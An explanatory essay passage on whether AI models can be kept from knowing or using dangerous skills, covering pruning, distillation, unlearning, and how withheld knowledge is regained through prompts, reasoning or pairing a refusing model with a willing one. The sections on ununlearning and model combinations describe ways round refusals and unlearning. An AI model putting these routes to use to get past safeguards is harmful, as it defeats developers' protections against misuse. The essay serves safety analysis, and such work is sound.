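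These levels can differ because the service runs looser classifiers around the same weights, as trusted access does, or because the laboratory trains a variant to behave differently. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that a June update made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive and more capable. The updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an agent can reproduce known software flaws, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. In August OpenAI followed it with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

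The two models differ little on CyberGym because the general model already had nearly all of the skill that the test measures, so the special version mostly changed what users were allowed to do with it. Under least privilege, the public model would lack the skill, and a vetted security firm would get an extra component that supplied it. OpenAI's arrangement is easier to build and lets a defender start work as soon as the vetting is complete.

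### Why a narrow skill may need broad training

The remaining option is to build a smaller model that never learned the skills and knowledge its task doesn't need, or has had them removed. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) describes two problems with this. A model may be unable to learn a narrow skill from narrow data, and if it learns the skill from broad data, the developer may be unable to remove the other skills and knowledge afterwards.

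They showed the first problem with a puzzle about strings of 0s and 1s. Each string has 64 task bits and four control bits, and each control bit stands for a fixed set of four task bits. If only one control bit is on, the network must determine whether its four task bits contain an odd number of 1s. If all four control bits are on, the network must do the same for the 16 task bits in their sets combined. The network is not given the list of which task bits belong to which set.

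None of the 40 networks trained only on the 16-bit problem had learned it after two billion examples. When training also included the four-bit problems, 27 of 40 networks learned the 16-bit problem, typically within 200 million examples.

The long problem is hard to learn directly because a network that has found 15 of the 16 bits still guesses right only half of the time, so it gets no signal that it is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the four short problems can combine their answers instead of finding all 16 bits at once. Networks with two hidden layers learned the long problem faster than networks with one, which fits this explanation, because the first layer can solve the short problems and the second can combine them.

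Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle contrived and note that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. In most real skills, partial success also earns some credit. Still, a pharmacy assistant has to read a badly worded question and convert units before it can advise on a dose, and it may learn these skills slowly from text about medicines. If so, the developer has to start from a broad model and narrow it later.

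### Cutting out the rest

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network. To decide which neurons to keep, Michaud and colleagues scored each one by how much its removal changed the loss on the wanted skill,

score = | average loss with the neuron − average loss without it |,

and deleted the lowest-scoring neurons first. If each skill had its own neurons, this would remove the unwanted skills cleanly.

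They tried it on networks that had learned two separate families of the bit puzzles. The networks were densely connected, with no visible division between the families. Even after the team had deleted as many neurons as it could without losing the wanted skill, a little more training often brought back part of the unwanted one. The two skills separated well in some networks but not others, depending on the random starting weights.

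Since ordinary training gives a network no incentive to keep skills apart, the team added one. They trained each network further on the wanted skill alone, minimising

loss on the wanted skill + λ · Σ √(sum of the squared weights of each neuron),

where the sum runs over all neurons. The square root matters. A plain squared penalty pushes less and less as a neuron's weights shrink, so they rarely reach zero. This one pushes just as hard on a weak neuron as on a strong one, and a neuron that does nothing for the wanted skill disappears entirely. Afterwards the team could prune far more neurons, and in the network they show, the unwanted skill did not come back at any level of pruning.

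### Pruning against distillation

The main alternative to pruning is distillation, which here means training a small new network to reproduce a large network's outputs on the chosen task alone. Michaud and colleagues first compared the two methods on handwritten digits, with even digits as the narrow task. For a given amount of data, pruning reached 97% accuracy with smaller networks than distillation or training from scratch did. The other two methods couldn't reliably reach that accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

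They then tried to make language models that predict only Python code. They pruned the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and retrained what was left on Python files. For comparison, they distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama into new small models and trained others from scratch. Pruning needed much less data to reach a given loss at a given size. *FineScope* (2025) likewise prunes a general model and fine-tunes it for one domain, using a sparse autoencoder to pick the training text.

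The comparison measures efficiency, which gives pruning a large advantage because the pruned model starts with weights from Llama's pretraining, while the distilled model starts with random ones. For withholding knowledge, this is a drawback, because the surviving weights may still hold traces of everything else Llama learned. A model that starts from random weights and is distilled on Python files inherits no such traces. For the same reason, distillation can repair unlearning that leaves traces behind.

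Pruning looks even less selective because deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the lowest-scoring ones, once Michaud and colleagues had retrained the model for a while. Llama doesn't seem to have a set of Python neurons that this method can find, so it probably has no separate set for cookery or virology that pruning would remove. The team did not test what else their Python models could do, which they list as a limitation. A better way of choosing neurons might separate the skills more cleanly.

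Of the three products a vendor might sell as a pharmacy model, only the smaller one certainly has something missing. Teaching a model to decline removes nothing, and training it on more pharmacy text removes other knowledge only by accident. Pruning permanently deletes weights, but the evidence that this also removes an unwanted skill comes from toy networks and depends on the extra penalty. A distilled model is more likely to lack knowledge of virology, provided the vendor started from random weights and kept virology out of the training text. The pharmacy can check a pruned or distilled model with a relearning test that compares it with a model of the same size that never saw the subject.

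## Rebuilding withheld knowledge from context, reasoning and other models

Suppose the pharmacy's distilled model passes its relearning test, so its weights hold almost no virology. A customer can still paste a virology paper into the chat, and the assistant may have a web search tool or a helper model whose virology knowledge was never removed. This objection applies to every method of restricting a model, because removing knowledge from the weights doesn't stop the system as a whole from getting it back.

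### What a part may do and what it can bring about

The objection is old in computer security, and it rests on the distinction between permission and authority that Miller and Shapiro described. In an example from Miller's thesis *Robust Composition* (2006), Bob isn't permitted to write to a password file, but Alice is, and she writes whatever Bob asks her to. Bob therefore has the authority to change the file, though a list of his permissions wouldn't show it. Miller notes that Saltzer and Schroeder's rule could mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous.

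To check that Bob can never change the file, an operator can choose between several tests, which Miller ranks by how much they cover:

current permissions ⊆ actual authority ⊆ behaviour-based bound ⊆ connection-only bound.

Current permissions are easy to check, but they leave out what a program can do through Alice. The operator wants to know actual authority, but nobody can calculate it in general because it depends on everything every program might do. The connection-only bound assumes that each program passes on whatever it can. It is easy to calculate and covers every danger, but it rules out many harmless arrangements. The behaviour-based bound also uses what the operator knows about some of the programs, such as that Alice checks each request first. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later defined these ideas formally.

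Testing the pharmacy model's weights alone is like checking only Bob's current permissions. An operator who set a bound based only on connections would have to assume that an assistant with web search can regain everything on the web, which would rule out almost any useful assistant. To set a bound based on behaviour, the operator needs to establish what the model can do with the documents it finds and whether a filter would block those documents. An operator can sometimes prove how Alice's code behaves, but can only test a language model on samples, so the result is an estimate.

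Capability tokens depend on a rule in Miller's model that a program without a token can get one only from a program that has it. The rule does not cover plain data, so a language model can regain some withheld knowledge by reasoning, without anyone supplying it.

### Supplying it in the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that unlearning can't by itself keep a model from using forbidden knowledge. Write M for the original model, M̂ for the model after unlearning, and X̂ for questions on the forbidden subject. "Ununlearning" succeeds when a suitable prompt makes the two models behave alike:

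M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂).

In the paper's example, a model must not reason about tigers. It has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Even if the developer removes "tiger" perfectly, the model still needs "cat", "big" and "striped" for other animals, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "striped" as well would make this harder, but it would also damage the model's knowledge of zebras. The argument also applies to filtered training data, since no unlearning method can do better than a model trained without the word.

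*UnUnlearning* presents an argument but no experiment, and its tiger example is easy because the definition fits on one line and the user already knows it. For a real subject, rebuilding the knowledge depends on how much the user must supply and how well the model can use it. The evidence on facts is discouraging for filtering, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt contained the right abstract.

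Skills seem harder to supply. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on English text published before 1931, before digital computers existed. They gave a series of such models some example Python programs in the prompt and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than matching models trained on the web. Every correct answer was a one-line program or a small change to an example. One model, given a function that shifts each letter forward five places, wrote the reverse function by changing a plus to a minus. Scores rose slowly but steadily with scale, so a much larger model might learn considerably more from the same examples.

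### Working it out from what the model kept

A developer who deletes every statement of a fact may leave hints about it elsewhere in the training data. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether a model can combine such hints in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They invented names for five real cities, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between these and other cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. One training example gives the distance to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres.

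A single distance places the unknown city on a circle around Sydney. A second distance gives another circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third usually identifies the right one. No training example named Paris, but after about 5,000 examples for each city, the model could often identify the city, its country and a typical food without writing out its reasoning.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both models. The results were still unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated patterns. In another task, GPT-3.5 failed to learn some unknown mathematical functions from their inputs and outputs. The derivation in the Paris result is also modest, because the model had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to attach a new name to it. Someone rebuilding a withheld laboratory method would have no complete version available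 under another name.

Models can also make inferences from statements in a prompt. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models, with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters, on prompts that stated two relationships among three people or things. For example, if Ana is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, the model should infer that Ana is Carla's grandmother. In most of the 14 settings, sufficiently large models answered such questions reliably, even about unfamiliar names. A reasoning model can chain many of these short inferences before it answers. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore sets a stricter goal for unlearning in reasoning models: neither the written reasoning nor the final answer should reveal or rebuild the forgotten information.

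The developer could try to stop the model from deriving a withheld fact by also removing the facts that imply it, but this could damage other knowledge. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that making a model forget one entity, such as a person or a brand, can damage what it knows about others that share internal representations with it, even when the entities have no obvious connection. Their experiments covered three fields of knowledge and two families of models, but didn't test whether a model can work out what it has lost. If each removal can damage apparently unrelated knowledge, the total damage from removing a fact and everything that implies it will be hard to predict.

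### Facts that somebody has to observe

Better reasoning can't recover everything. Let K be all the information a model has, in its weights and its prompt, and let Y be a withheld fact. Whatever answer f(K) the model reaches, a standard result in information theory says that

I(f(K); Y) ≤ I(K; Y),

where I is mutual information, the measure that Deeb and Roger used to define removal. Reasoning can bring out what K already implies about Y, but it can't add to it. If K contains nothing about a customer's date of birth, the model can only guess, however long it thinks. The product of 17 and 23 is the opposite case. The rules of arithmetic determine the answer completely, so the model only has to do the work.

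Most of what a developer might withhold lies between arithmetic and the birthday. Exploit writing is closer to arithmetic, because the flaw is in the program's code and an agent with a shell can test its attempts. How a mutation changes a particular virus is closer to the birthday, because someone first had to measure it. But biology has regularities, and Maiwald and colleagues' filtered model got better at predicting viral mutations after training on laboratory results for other proteins. So observed facts should be harder to derive than skills, and arbitrary facts should be the hardest.

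Models trained only on old text offer a rough test of whether a model can rebuild withheld knowledge. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to their 13-billion-parameter model. Surprise rose for events after the model's 1930 cutoff, most sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s. The model had learned some details of the Second World War, but only from later text that the filter missed. When a filtered model gives an answer that was meant to be withheld, it may likewise have learned it from a missed document, so testers should check for leaks before crediting the answer to reasoning.

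Scientific theories are harder to rebuild, because the observations may be available while the explanation is missing. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, summarises several attempts reported in *Nature*. Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and described the photoelectric effect to it, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed. Another team, including the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, gave a model several simulated planetary systems. It produced a different wrong law for each system instead of Newton's law of gravity. A much smaller test, *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026), found that a model with 110 million parameters occasionally came close to the idea of a moving Earth but couldn't sustain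 an explanation over several sentences.

Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that this failure is structural. On this view, a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but couldn't form those assumptions from scarce observations. A developer shouldn't rely on that limit. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan called the result real conceptual progress because the AI had introduced small new abstractions. Withheld knowledge is also easier to recover than a new theory is to invent, because somebody already knows the missing assumption. A user who has read about it can type it into the prompt, and the model then only has to work out the consequences, which Zahavy accepts it can do.

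Stronger reasoning therefore weakens restrictions on mathematics, programming and anything else the model can work out from the knowledge it keeps, but it has much less effect on restrictions on unpublished measurements. Some research groups are building systems in which an AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. An agent with access to such a laboratory could make the missing measurements itself, so withholding this kind of knowledge also involves controlling the agent's tools.

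### Combining a strong model with a willing one

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) paired strong models that refuse harmful requests with weaker models that are more willing to help. The strong model contributed without producing anything harmful. On 300 harmful programming tasks, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither got much above 3% alone.

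The largest gain among the pairs was from 3% to 43%. Mistral 7B, which succeeded on 24% of the tasks alone, reached 50% with the same partner. In a second test, on hacking tasks, the best pair succeeded 22% of the time and the best single model about 11%. Results generally improved as either partner became stronger. Claude 3 Opus, one of the models tested, wrote both sets of tasks, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but a 40-point rise is too large to dismiss.

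These strong models had the skills but refused to use them, so the experiment shows a limit of refusals. Removing a skill should help more, because the strong model then couldn't contribute it. The strong model would still contribute general reasoning, which the weak model could combine with whatever it knows about the forbidden subject. Jones and colleagues leave pairs of models with different information to future work. The information limit applies to the two models' combined knowledge, so they can't produce a fact together if that knowledge contains nothing about it. Testing each model separately doesn't rule out such knowledge, because two pieces of information can be useless alone and reveal a fact together, like an encrypted message and its key.

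The pharmacy can control some combinations of models. If its assistant lacks knowledge of virology but may consult an unrestricted model, the assistant has authority over virology in Miller's sense. The pharmacy can prevent this with capability tokens that specify which helpers the assistant may call. But it cannot stop a customer from copying an answer into a second model at home.

### Watching the prompt and raising the cost

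GRAM is Roland and colleagues' method of building removable modules into a model. In an online discussion of it, they consider the objection that a user could give an advanced model a huge amount of virology and have it derive dangerous instructions. They reply that the developer of a hosted model can monitor what users supply and flag it before the model answers. They add that making someone rebuild the knowledge is at least as good as giving it to them, and uses more of the attacker's computing power.

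Supplying withheld knowledge through the context takes extra computation. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a model with 5 billion parameters needs about 2 trillion operations for a question and answer totalling 200 tokens. Reading a million tokens of virology first takes another 10,000 trillion, or 5,000 times as many, and attention adds more for long texts. But a service can store the processed text and reuse it for later questions, so it may have to do most of this computation only once. Finding the right million tokens is probably a bigger obstacle for someone who doesn't know the subject.

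Monitoring works best at catching withheld knowledge that users supply in documents. A million tokens of virology is easy to notice in a pharmacy chat, but at a vaccine company it would look like ordinary work, so a classifier would still have to judge what the user wanted. Shumailov and colleagues point out that filtering has limits because the danger of a text depends on its context. They add that a malicious user can learn from a refusal which material matters.

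The reply is weaker for the other routes. When a model derives something from what it kept, there may be no suspicious document to flag. The GPT-3.5 experiment also shows that a model can combine hints without writing down its reasoning. When a user divides a task between two companies' models, each company sees only its own part, which may be harmless by itself.

### When the user has the weights

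With an open-weight model, users can run everything on their own machines, where nobody monitors them. The cost argument is also much weaker, because users can fine-tune the model on the documents once instead of supplying them in every conversation. This fine-tuning took little computing in Maiwald and colleagues' protein study.

An open-weight model's remaining protections are the difficulty of getting the material and the limits of the model's reasoning. Getting the material is a minor obstacle for textbook virology, but it can be a serious one for unpublished laboratory results, because no amount of computing replaces a measurement that the user doesn't have. The protection from limited reasoning will weaken over time. The published weights stay the same, but the user can later give the same documents to a stronger open model or use the two models together.

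Open models also affect restrictions on hosted ones, since a user can combine the two and have any open model that complies do the parts of a task the hosted model refuses. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing a model for as long as it is deployed, because each new release creates new combinations. A company can respond to a bad test result by changing or withdrawing a hosted model, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.
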